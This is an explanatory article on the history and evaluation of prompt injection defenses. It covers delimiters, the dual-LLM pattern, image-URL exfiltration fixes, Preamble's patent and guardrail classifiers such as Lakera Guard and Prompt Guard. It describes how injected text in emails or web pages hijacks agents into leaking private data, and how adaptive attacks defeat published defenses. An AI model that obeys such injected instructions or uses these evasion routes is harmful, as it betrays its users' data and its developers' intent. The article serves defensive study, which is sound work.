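# Where lasting defenses against prompt injection came from

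## What prompt injection is and what it means for a defense to last

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts text somewhere the model will read it, such as an email, a web page, or a CV with a line of white text on a white background. The model then follows that text as an instruction, against the wishes of the software's user or developer. The harm depends on what the software can do. A hijacked translation tool might produce a poem about pirates instead of a translation, while a hijacked *agent* (a language model that can use tools to do things like send email or edit files) might send its owner's private documents to a stranger.

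Nobody has published a general solution to prompt injection. There are many partial defenses, and some have lasted much longer than others. What the model receives as input helps explain why.

### How a stranger's email becomes a command

Simon Willison (2024), an independent software developer who has blogged about prompt injection since 2022, gives the example of an assistant that can search, read and send its owner's email. The owner asks it to find the latest email about a trip and forward the flight number to their partner. The assistant's software assembles an input for the model, starting with the developer's standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*, which explain what tools exist and how to call them. The owner's request follows. The model responds with a call to the search tool, ordinary code runs the search, and the software adds the emails it finds to the end of the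 same input. The model then processes the whole input and produces what should come next.

Suppose one of those emails comes from a stranger and contains an instruction for the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. That instruction appears below the owner's request in the same input, written in the same sort of English. All of the input is converted to *tokens*, short pieces of text that each have a number. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* that this conversion removes any difference between instructions and other text, leaving a single list of integers.

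Developers of modern models try to distinguish the sources of input with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from, for example, the system prompt, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which system prompts take priority over user messages and the model may use a tool's output as information but never follow it as instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream, and the model has to learn from training how much weight to give them.

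Language models seem to learn poorly how to tell where text came from. Ye and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then tested text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag, the probes mostly classified it as user text. The models were identifying the source of text largely by how it sounded. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about the source, and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

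### The name, and why the SQL remedy doesn't carry over

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was supposed to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in it instead. The next day, Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

The startup Preamble had found the flaw earlier. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), it reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, and made the report public only on September 22, after the name "prompt injection" had caught on. A later retrospective, Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI*, adds that the company had also designed a remedy at the time, which split the input into "trusted" and "untrusted" tokens. Dated emails support the disclosure, but the evidence for the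 remedy is mainly the company's own recollection.

Willison took the name from SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in web software. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A vulnerable website builds a command by pasting whatever a visitor typed as a username into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. The fix is the *parameterized query*, in which the programmer sends the command with a placeholder, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and sends the username separately. The database determines the command's structure before it inserts the username, so nothing in the username can become a command.

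Willison hoped for the same solution here, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with those two slots, and that attacks placed in the data slot still worked on it. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had no idea how to beat it reliably. In April 2023, he added a note to the original post calling the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the models then available.

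A database can keep code and data apart because SQL has a grammar that lets the parser tell which is which. English has no grammar that serves this purpose. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with older flaws in which systems treated data as commands: buffer overflows in the 1990s, then SQL injection and cross-site scripting (where a web page runs code that a visitor inserted). Its table lists a structural fix for each of the older flaws but marks prompt injection "(open)".

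In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, went further and called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Experienced web developers hear "injection" and assume that a familiar kind of patch must exist, but inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can always trick into misusing them, given enough effort.

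This argument shows that the database's guarantee isn't available for language models. It leaves open whether training can push the failure rate very low, and David C says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". It also explains why some defenders try to make the model less likely to obey the wrong text, while others assume that it sometimes will and limit what can happen next.

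### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a user might tell a translation app to write a poem instead, overriding the developer's instructions. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the model reads while working for somebody else, like the stranger's email above. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system, but does need a good guess about what the model will read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer run untrusted code.

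A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for making a weapon. It needs no third party, and if it works, the user gets what they wanted.

People draw the line between prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. Under Willison's definition, an attack is prompt injection if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak works against the model designer's intent, and a prompt injection works against the user's. Hijacking a translation app is prompt injection under Willison's definition but fits the second definition poorly. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP, a body that ranks software security risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, both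 classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

Someone who buys a filter trained on jailbreaks may find that it blocks a request for a napalm recipe but allows a polite request to forward the sales figures, which is objectionable only because the wrong person is asking. Indirect injection is the harder problem for agents, and most of the defenses discussed below address it.

### Putting numbers on a defense

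Studies usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves the goal the study defines. One study may count a fixed phrase in the model's output as success, while another may count an unauthorized bank transfer, so rates from different studies often can't be compared.

An attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, doing coding work. The attacker got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

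A defense can also achieve a low attack success rate by making the system useless. For example, an assistant that refuses to open email is safe from malicious email. So researchers also report *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes with the defense on.

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that combines 97 realistic tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Ordinary code checks what the agent did. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has over 900 combinations.

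Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility with and without an attack. Under attack, the agent must finish the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. They also found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. A weak model that follows an injected instruction often fails at the attacker's task too, so a low attack success rate can reflect either a good defense or a model that isn't capable enough to carry out the attack.

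Defenses can be tested with static or adaptive attacks. In a *static* attack, the tester fixes the text in advance, without regard to the defense. In an *adaptive* attack, the attacker studies the defense and revises the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops one particular attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should assume the attacker knows how the system works, a security principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and has plenty of computing power. Under those conditions, they broke twelve published defenses in October 2025, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concluded that static examples are "an almost useless way to evaluate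 these defenses". That is slightly too strong, since passing a static test is very weak evidence that a defense works, but failing one is proof that it doesn't.

### Better odds or a guarantee

In a July 2025 account of how it protects its own products, Microsoft divides defenses into two kinds. A *probabilistic* defense makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A *deterministic* defense rules out a particular attack by design, whatever the model does.

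Spotlighting, a Microsoft method, is a probabilistic defense. The software marks outside text, for example by putting a special character between all the words, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey marked text. The model usually complies. Microsoft's defense against one kind of data leak is deterministic. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed the company that an injected instruction could leak private data through the web address of an image, Microsoft changed its software to block that route. An attacker may still fool the model but can't use an image address to get the data out.

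Microsoft says it prefers guarantees where it can get them, but they are narrow. Preventing an assistant from leaking data through images doesn't stop it from leaking the same data by email or writing a false summary. Nobody knows how to detect injected text deterministically, so any defense that relies on recognizing attacks can only make them less likely to succeed.

Willison has argued since 2023 that a fix that works 99% of the time is not good enough in security, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. Microsoft argues that probabilistic defenses are useful as one layer among several because they make attacks harder. The disagreement is partly about stakes. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable in a tool that summarizes public web pages, but it is much harder to accept in one that can move money.

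### Three ways for a defense to last

Durability could mean several things, and three of them are worth testing for:

- The defense withstands adaptive attacks. A pass is always provisional, because somebody may try harder next year, and a defense that nobody has seriously attacked hasn't passed anything yet.
- It remains in use. Companies keep it in their products, or security bodies keep recommending it, after the first enthusiasm has gone. This is evidence that people find it worth the cost, which is weaker than evidence that it works.
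- Later designs build on it. The original may never have shipped, or may have had holes, but its central idea turns up in its successors.

A defense can pass one of these tests and fail another. When Nasr and colleagues tried AgentDojo's static attacks against spotlighting, the success rate was as low as 1%, but their adaptive attack raised it above 95%. Yet spotlighting was on Microsoft's list of defenses that July, and in December, two months after the adaptive result, David C was still telling developers that marking data this way can make injection harder. That is probably true against attackers who put in little effort. The dual-LLM pattern, Willison's 2023 proposal to keep untrusted text away from the model that acts, is the opposite case. Narisetty and colleagues list it only as a design, but they place it at the start of the line that leads to the deterministic systems of 2025.

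### Who does the work

These defenses came from independent writers, universities, large AI laboratories, and *vendors*, meaning companies that sell security products or testing for AI systems. It is reasonable to ask which group moved the field forward, but authorship does not divide neatly among them.

Kai Greshake, first author of the paper that introduced indirect injection, listed affiliations with both Saarland University and a security company, sequire technology. Three of AgentDojo's six authors belonged to both ETH Zurich and a startup, Invariant Labs. Nasr and colleagues include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and several smaller organizations. One of them, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, had also worked on AgentDojo. The role-confusion paper has three authors, two who describe themselves as independent and one at MIT. Microsoft is also hard to classify,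 because it publishes research on prompt injection, defends its own products against it, and sells customers a *guardrail classifier*, a separate model that labels text as safe or malicious.

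## A blogger's 2023 proposal to keep untrusted text away from the model that acts

Most early remedies for prompt injection changed the wording of the prompt. A developer could try one in minutes, and it would often stop the first attack they thought of.

### The first remedies

Goodside, whose examples made the attack famous in September 2022, also tried to stop it. In his translation prompt, he warned GPT-3 that the text might contain directions designed to trick it, and that it was "imperative" not to listen. The model followed the injected instruction anyway. He then proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks, in the strict style that programs use to exchange data. Another user, Brian Mastenbrook, soon found an input that got through, as Willison recorded in *Prompt injection*, his running series of posts.

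Quotation marks used this way are a *delimiter*, a marker showing where untrusted text begins and ends. By May 2023, a course by Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng, made "in partnership with OpenAI", taught delimiters as a way to avoid prompt injection. When Willison ran the course's own example, the delimiters blocked the injection. He then got past them with two short inputs, one of which did not use the delimiters. A developer can strip delimiters out of the user's text or generate random ones for each request, but this only helps against attackers who try to forge them. As far as Willison knew, this was the first proposed solution OpenAI had published, and the choice dismayed him.

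Delimiters are still in use. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* tells developers to put a fresh random sequence around untrusted text, and suggests repeating the instructions before and after it. Salesforce says only that the random sequence makes an attack harder, which is more defensible than the course's claim. Microsoft's spotlighting, from 2024, is a related but more elaborate technique.

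Other people wanted a second AI to look for attacks, either in the user's text before it reached the main model or in the model's output. Willison rejected this on September 17, 2022, in a post titled *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. The detector is also a language model reading untrusted text, so it has the same weakness it is supposed to guard against. Marco Buono had already written an input that fooled both the translator and the detector.

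Willison also expected false alarms. In the 2000s, some web forums tried to block attacks by deleting anything that looked like HTML, the code web pages are written in, so their users couldn't discuss HTML. A translation tool with an injection filter would likewise refuse to translate a blog post about prompt injection. His deeper objection was that nobody can show that an extra layer of AI has closed a security hole, whereas a developer who forgets to protect a database query can apply a known fix that is certain to work. He added that even a developer who found a reliable prompt would have to start again with every new version of the model.

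Not everyone was so gloomy. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, recommended stacking several partial measures:

- a "preflight" test, which puts the user's text into a trial prompt that should return a random code, and rejects the text if anything else comes back
- limits on the length of the input and the characters it may contain
- checks that the output has the expected format
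- monitoring to identify and block malicious accounts

Selvi thought the combination could make a harmful attack "nearly impossible". That is believable for an application that expects a phone number, since it can refuse everything except digits and a few symbols, but an assistant that reads email can't restrict its input that tightly.

There was also an early attempt to change the model itself. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes 2022 experiments that tested GPT-3-era models against injection and tried a trained defense. The paper appeared only in September 2025, too late to influence the people choosing remedies in 2022.

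Willison's verdict on AI detectors has held up fairly well. Zabihi (2025), co-founder of Superagent, a security vendor that sells them, argues that builders can now use AI to defend their agents, but concedes that Willison was "mostly right at the time".

### Two models and a controller

By spring 2023, developers were connecting language models to tools through ChatGPT Plugins and open-source libraries such as LangChain. Willison wanted an assistant that could, for instance, update his to-do list from a colleague's latest email. He still had no way to stop a model from following injected instructions, so he asked what part of such an assistant people could responsibly build anyway.

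The usual defense was to ask the user to approve every risky action. Willison called this the best defense then available but expected it to fail, because people who see enough approval boxes learn to click "OK" without reading. He preferred to deny any model that reads untrusted text access to actions an attacker could abuse. If the model also handled private data, he wanted it to contact only services that could be trusted with that data and to produce no outbound links or images. Under those rules, an email assistant could do almost nothing about the messages it reads.

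On April 25, 2023, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models so that only one is under the strictest restrictions. The *privileged* model takes requests from the user and has access to the tools. The *quarantined* model reads anything that might contain an attack and has no tools, and the designer assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". The *controller*, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them, runs the tools and stores text under names such as `$VAR1`.

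Willison's example is a request to summarize the user's latest email:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model responds with a command to fetch the latest email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to run the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1".
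5. The controller swaps the real email in for `$VAR1` and sends the prompt to the quarantined model, which writes a summary.
6. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is finished.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to display "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

Now suppose the email came from a stranger and tells the assistant to forward the company's sales figures. The quarantined model receives that instruction and may well follow it, but it can't send email, so it can only write a bad summary. The privileged model could send the figures, but it receives only the user's request, some status messages and two variable names. The controller handles the stranger's text as a string of characters, without interpreting it.

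This provides part of the protection that parameterized queries give databases. The variable name acts like the question mark in a query, because the privileged model decides what to do with the email before the software fills in the contents. Willison had hoped in 2022 that AI companies would build this separation into the model. The dual-LLM pattern puts it in the software around the model, so developers can add it without the model maker's help.

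The privileged model sees the quarantined model's output in only one case. If the quarantined model has to sort text into fixed categories, such as labelling an email as an invoice, an invitation or something else, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and then pass it on. An attacker might still get an invoice labelled as an invitation, but can't send the privileged model a new instruction this way, because the controller would reject any answer that wasn't on the list.

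Free text never qualifies for this exception. Developers were starting to feed one model's output into another, and Willison warned that an injected instruction could be passed along with it. A summary of a malicious email, for example, might still contain the attack. He therefore wanted everything the quarantined model produced to count as "potentially radioactive", however many steps it had passed through.

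### Confused deputies and least privilege

Willison presented the most dangerous kind of prompt injection as a case of the *confused deputy*, the older security problem behind David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy". In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to update a billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills without breaking any rule. An email assistant is in the same position when a stranger who can't read the owner's messages asks it to forward them.

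The other old idea behind the pattern is *least privilege*, the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. Willison's post doesn't use the phrase, but the quarantined model clearly follows the principle, since summarizing an email doesn't require permission to send one.

Least privilege alone would not have been enough, because the privileged model has to keep its powers. The design also needs to control what reaches that model. Willison calls the quarantined text "tainted", a word programmers already used for data from untrusted sources. The controller tracks the tainted text and makes sure the privileged model never reads it.

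### A solution its author called "pretty bad"

Willison warned that the pattern makes an assistant much more complicated to build, and that a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would waste all the effort. He also expected the assistant to be worse to use. The privileged model can't read the email, so it can't work out what to do about it, and the assistant mostly can't handle a request like "deal with whatever Julia needs". The to-do list is easier, because the controller can add the quarantined model's list of tasks without showing it to the privileged model.

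The pattern is still vulnerable to attacks that trick the user. It assumes that the user's own input is trustworthy, but somebody may persuade the user to paste in malicious text. The quarantined model's output can also persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website. Willison distrusted AI detectors, but he thought a model that warned users about suspicious copying and pasting might help, since a false alarm would do little harm.

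He called the solution "pretty bad" and asked readers for a better one. He had missed at least one problem. Google DeepMind's CaMeL paper pointed out in 2025 that an attacker can still corrupt the data that the privileged model passes along without seeing it, such as the address for a reply.

The post contained no working implementation and no experiment. This matters less for its security argument than it would for a filter, because whether a filter works depends on how a model behaves, which only testing can show. The central claim of the dual-LLM pattern is that the privileged model never receives untrusted text, and a developer can check that by reading the controller's code. But the post didn't show how many useful tasks such an assistant would still complete, or how often programmers would write the controller correctly.

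### Rehberger and the leaking images

Willison's rule against outbound images reflected a recent discovery. When a model's reply contained an image's web address, many chat applications displayed the image, which made the user's browser contact that address automatically. An attacker who controlled the reply could therefore choose the address and have the model add private data to it. On April 14, 2023, eleven days before the dual-LLM post, Willison (2023) linked to Roman Samoilenko's demonstration of this leak in ChatGPT. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*, Johann Rehberger independently found the same flaw that spring.

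Rehberger reported it to Microsoft on April 8, 2023, according to *Bing Chat* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He showed that an attacker needed only a comment or an advertisement on a web page to steal other information from the page when someone used Bing Chat to discuss it. Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had fixed the problem. Rehberger tried his earlier attacks again and they no longer worked.

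He could see that part of the reason was a *content security policy* Microsoft had added, which is a list that a website gives the browser of the places it may load things from. For images, the list now contained only a few of Microsoft's own Bing addresses, so the browser would refuse to contact any other server for an image, whatever address the model wrote. Microsoft later took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

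In Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, Rehberger thanked Microsoft, Anthropic and Zapier for addressing flaws he had reported. OpenAI, which first received a report about images on April 9, 2023, had answered "won't fix" but changed course that December. Willison (2023) found the new measure a bit odd, because ChatGPT checked whether each outside image was "safe" instead of blocking them all. Google accepted Rehberger's report about its Vertex AI service within 22 minutes on August 30 and had a fix in place by October 19, according to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*.

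The flaw kept appearing in new products. When GitHub fixed it in Copilot Chat in June 2024 by disabling images from untrusted addresses, Willison (2024) listed five earlier cases, including Google Bard and Amazon Q. The remedy was well known by then, but each team seemed to apply it only after someone reported the flaw in its own product.

Attackers also had other routes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* describes a different leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Rehberger disclosed in August 2024. A list of trusted addresses also fails to protect data if attackers can use a service on the list to leak it. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* reports that in June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in the same product that leaked data through a Bing service on the trusted list. If that account is right,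 the data leaked even though the browser enforced the list correctly.

Willison published a general design that nobody had built, whereas Rehberger reported one specific leak, and a large company shipped a deterministic defense against it within ten weeks. Both men accepted that the model might follow the attacker's instructions, and neither remedy depended on detecting those instructions.

### What Preamble can document

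The startup Preamble says it designed its split between trusted and untrusted tokens in 2022. If so, it had a remedy before either of them.

Preamble's claim to have found the attack first won some early recognition. Its Jonathan Cefalu announced the discovery in a comment on *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (Schneier, 2022), and by December 2022 Selvi had credited him with the first report. Preamble had called the attack "command injection". The name "prompt injection" also predates Willison's post. Willison has since credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining it on May 13, 2022.

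The best evidence for the remedy is a patent, *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* (Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman, 2026). It traces its origin to two provisional applications from May 4 and May 12, 2022, both titled "Mitigation for Command Injection in GPT". A full application followed on May 4, 2023. Preamble (2024) announced its first patent on the system in October 2024, and this second one followed in April 2026.

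The patent describes three methods. The first is a classifier that finds commands in the user's text and deletes them. In the second, the software tags every token with its source and removes instructions tagged as untrusted. Training also heavily penalizes the model for following any instruction that contains even one token from the user. The third feeds trusted and untrusted text to the model as separate sequences and uses the same kind of training. The inventors compare this to hardware that refuses to run anything stored in memory reserved for data, and mention the Burroughs 5000, a 1961 computer that marked each word of memory as either code or data.

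So Preamble had filed for some kind of remedy within a day of reporting the problem. It is less certain how much of the token design was in those first filings, because the published text belongs to the later application. The separation of trusted and untrusted tokens is documented by May 4, 2023, nine days after Willison's post, but it may well be a year older.

Preamble's idea was not an early version of Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which the model with the tools gets none of the untrusted text. Preamble's separate sequences still deliver that text to the model that carries out the instructions, and rely on training to make the model ignore any commands in it. The tagging method removes untrusted instructions before the model runs, but the software must first work out which parts of the text are instructions. Tags backed by training are closer to the role tags in today's models, which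 Ye and colleagues found to be a weak guide to where text came from. The patent gives no test results for any of the three methods, and patent examiners assess whether an idea is new without judging whether it stops attackers.

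## Guardrail classifiers sold from 2023 and the first outside tests of them

Willison objected in 2022 that an attacker could fool both an AI detector and the model behind it. Companies still began selling such detectors in 2023. These guardrail classifiers had a big practical advantage over the dual-LLM pattern because a developer could add one to an existing application with a few lines of code.

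### How a guardrail classifier works

Most guardrail classifiers begin as a small general-purpose language model, often a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa. The developer collects texts, labels each one safe or malicious, and trains the model to reproduce the labels. For one early detector, *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* reports training data of about 30% injections and 70% ordinary prompts. The attacks come from public datasets, research papers and security competitions. The Zurich company Lakera also collects them from Gandalf, its public prompt injection game, which it says has had over a million players.

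A guardrail classifier learns what attacks tend to look like, but it usually has no information about what the user asked for or what the application is supposed to do. Meta concedes in *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the documentation for its own detector, that the same text can be harmless in one application and malicious in another.

In an example from Lakera, a company's assistant answers employees' questions from internal documents, and somebody has hidden an instruction in one document that makes the assistant show people a phishing link. Before passing the document to the main model, the application sends the text to Lakera's classifier, Lakera Guard, which returns a flag if it detects an injection. The application's own code then handles the flag, for example by telling the employee that it can't process the document. The developer can run the employee's question and the model's answer through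 the same check.

Many classifiers return a confidence score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the application acts. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Prompt Guard can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer documents and scan the pieces in parallel.

The first Prompt Guard had three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. Meta suggested blocking a user's message only if it got the jailbreak label, because users need some freedom in how they give instructions. For outside text, it suggested blocking on either label, because a web page shouldn't be instructing the assistant. Meta's guide to the successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, lists only "benign" and "malicious". That is simpler, but developers can no longer use the labels to treat user messages and outside text differently.

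NVIDIA's software instead converts the text to an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. A *random forest*, a large set of simple decision trees that vote, then produces a label and a score. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, the product detects jailbreaks, so it should not be expected to stop a politely worded prompt injection in a stranger's email.

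### What the makers claimed

Lakera launched Lakera Guard on October 12, 2023, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Lakera and Deasie raise funding* (2023). At the end of November, the startup Laiyer AI released a free detector. In *Announcing LLM Guard 0.3.3 Release*, Laiyer AI credited earlier work by Jasper Schwenzow at Deepset and claimed that the new model "greatly outperforms" the alternatives. The security vendor Protect AI later offered the model as version 1 of its own detector. By the time version 2 came out in April 2024, version 1 had over 4.1 million downloads, according to Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard*.

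The documentation for v1 reports 99.99% accuracy on its evaluation set. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* has a more useful comparison, on 20,000 prompts from datasets that v2 had not trained on. Accuracy was 94.8% for v1 and 95.25% for v2. The v2 model caught 99.7% of the attacks, and 92% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that about half of the prompts were attacks and that v2 flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones.

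Protect AI had also removed most jailbreaks from v2's training data. It cited Willison's distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection and argued that jailbreaks needed a separate classifier. It warned that v2 handles only English and gives false alarms on system prompts.

Microsoft announced Prompt Shields on March 28, 2024, in a post by Zarfati (2024), *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*. The product has one shield for user messages and another for documents. When announcing its general availability, Microsoft called it "a robust defense" and named the insurer AXA as a customer, but gave no detection or false-alarm rates. Microsoft now uses Prompt Shields as one of several layers of defense in its own products.

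Meta followed with Prompt Guard in July 2024 and was more forthcoming. It reported that the detector caught 99.5% of injections in test data from the same sources as the training data, with false alarms on 0.8% of harmless text. On a separate set of difficult indirect injections, the detector caught only 71.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The second result is more relevant to the developer of an email assistant.

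NVIDIA published its detector on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on January 15, 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). The company claims that the detector misses 4.35% of jailbreaks and flags 0.42% of harmless prompts. Vijil claims that its detector, also from 2025, is 96.2% accurate on held-out parts of the two datasets used to train it.

Lakera advertised some of the best numbers. Its *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* lists a 97.7% score on Lakera's own PINT benchmark, a 0.16% false-positive rate, a delay of under 17 milliseconds and an integration time of under five minutes. Lakera describes PINT as 3,007 English inputs, including attacks from its private database, chat messages, long documents and harmless texts that resemble attacks. It keeps the dataset private so that nobody can train on it, and promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on it. That is a sensible precaution, but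 Lakera still wrote the test on which its product outscores others, and some of the test attacks come from the same private database that feeds the product.

*Gate AI* (2026), a paper from a competing vendor, traces Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.1–0.2% to another internal Lakera benchmark.

### Ten thousand false alarms

When attacks are rare, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's assistant reads one million documents a day, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier detects 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents. The classifier would catch 99 malicious documents and miss one, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

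If the company blocks everything the classifier flags, employees lose access to nearly 10,000 legitimate documents every day. Having people review the alarms instead, at a minute each, would take about 21 of them working full time, and one attack gets through either way.

In the same example, a classifier that matched Meta's own results on indirect injections would catch 71 attacks, miss 29, and raise the same 9,999 false alarms. The 9% false-alarm rate implied by Protect AI's own test of v2 would produce about 90,000. Lakera's advertised 0.16% would produce about 1,600, which is still sixteen for every real attack. The true share of malicious documents varies between applications, and false alarms are less of a problem where attacks are common, but most email isn't an attack on an AI assistant.

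Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked at which harmless texts classifiers mistake for attacks. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to find words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the sentences by hand. Protect AI v2 labelled one of them, "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", an injection.

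All four open detectors tested, including Protect AI v2 and Prompt Guard, correctly passed fewer than 60% of the harmless sentences, compared with the 50% a coin toss would pass. The sentences are deliberately difficult, so the detectors wouldn't necessarily flag 40% of normal traffic. The result suggests that they were reacting more to individual words than to what was being requested. Willison had predicted something like this in 2022, when he worried that an injection filter would stop people from discussing prompt injection.

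Li and Liu also tried to fix the problem by training their own classifier. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts from the flagged tokens and added them to the training data. The resulting detector averaged over 83% across tests of ordinary prompts, attacks and the difficult harmless sentences. This was clearly better than the other open detectors, but far from what the million-document example would require.

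### Outside tests, and vendors testing each other

When Palit and Woods began work on *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) at the University of Edinburgh in 2024, they found no formal studies of these products. They identified 13 tools, nine of them closed-source, and asked the makers of those nine for access. Too few agreed, so Palit and Woods could evaluate only seven tools. They combined a public dataset of 263 malicious and 399 benign prompts with new attacks on four imagined applications, including a translator and a personal finance chatbot.

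Lakera Guard and LLM Guard, the open toolkit for which Laiyer AI had built its detector, were the two best tools overall. GPT-3.5, which Palit and Woods used as a baseline, gave too many false alarms to be useful. This is decent independent support for Lakera, though companies that expected to do badly could easily stay out.

Lakera Guard did less well in other tests. Li and Liu found that it handled their difficult harmless sentences well but was weaker at catching attacks. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), which proposes a rival defense, gives results from two benchmarks. On PINT, Lakera's own benchmark, Lakera Guard scored 98.1% and Protect AI v1 scored 88.7%. In one set of results from GenTel-Bench, an academic benchmark, Lakera Guard scored 87.2% and Protect AI's detector 89.5%. Prompt Guard caught 97% of the attacks there, but nearly half of its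 alarms were false.

Vendors also tested each other's products. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024), NVIDIA's paper on its own detector, compared that detector with several alternatives. On a collection called JailbreakHub, NVIDIA's detector gave false alarms on 0.4% of harmless prompts, and Meta's Prompt Guard on 51%. But most of NVIDIA's training examples came from the same researchers who had assembled JailbreakHub, which may well have helped its detector.

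On a second collection, ToxicChat, the ranking reversed. The same NVIDIA detector missed 81% of the jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard missed 19% and kept its false alarms to 2%. To their credit, Galinkin and Sablotny published this result. Two buyers who each saw a different one of these results could reach opposite conclusions about the two products.

Meta used AgentDojo to compare Prompt Guard 2 with other detectors, at settings that reduced utility by 3%. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, the original Prompt Guard 67.6%, and Protect AI's detector 22.2%. Fixing the utility loss in advance is a good way to compare detectors because it stops a maker from improving one number by worsening the other, although Meta still chose the test.

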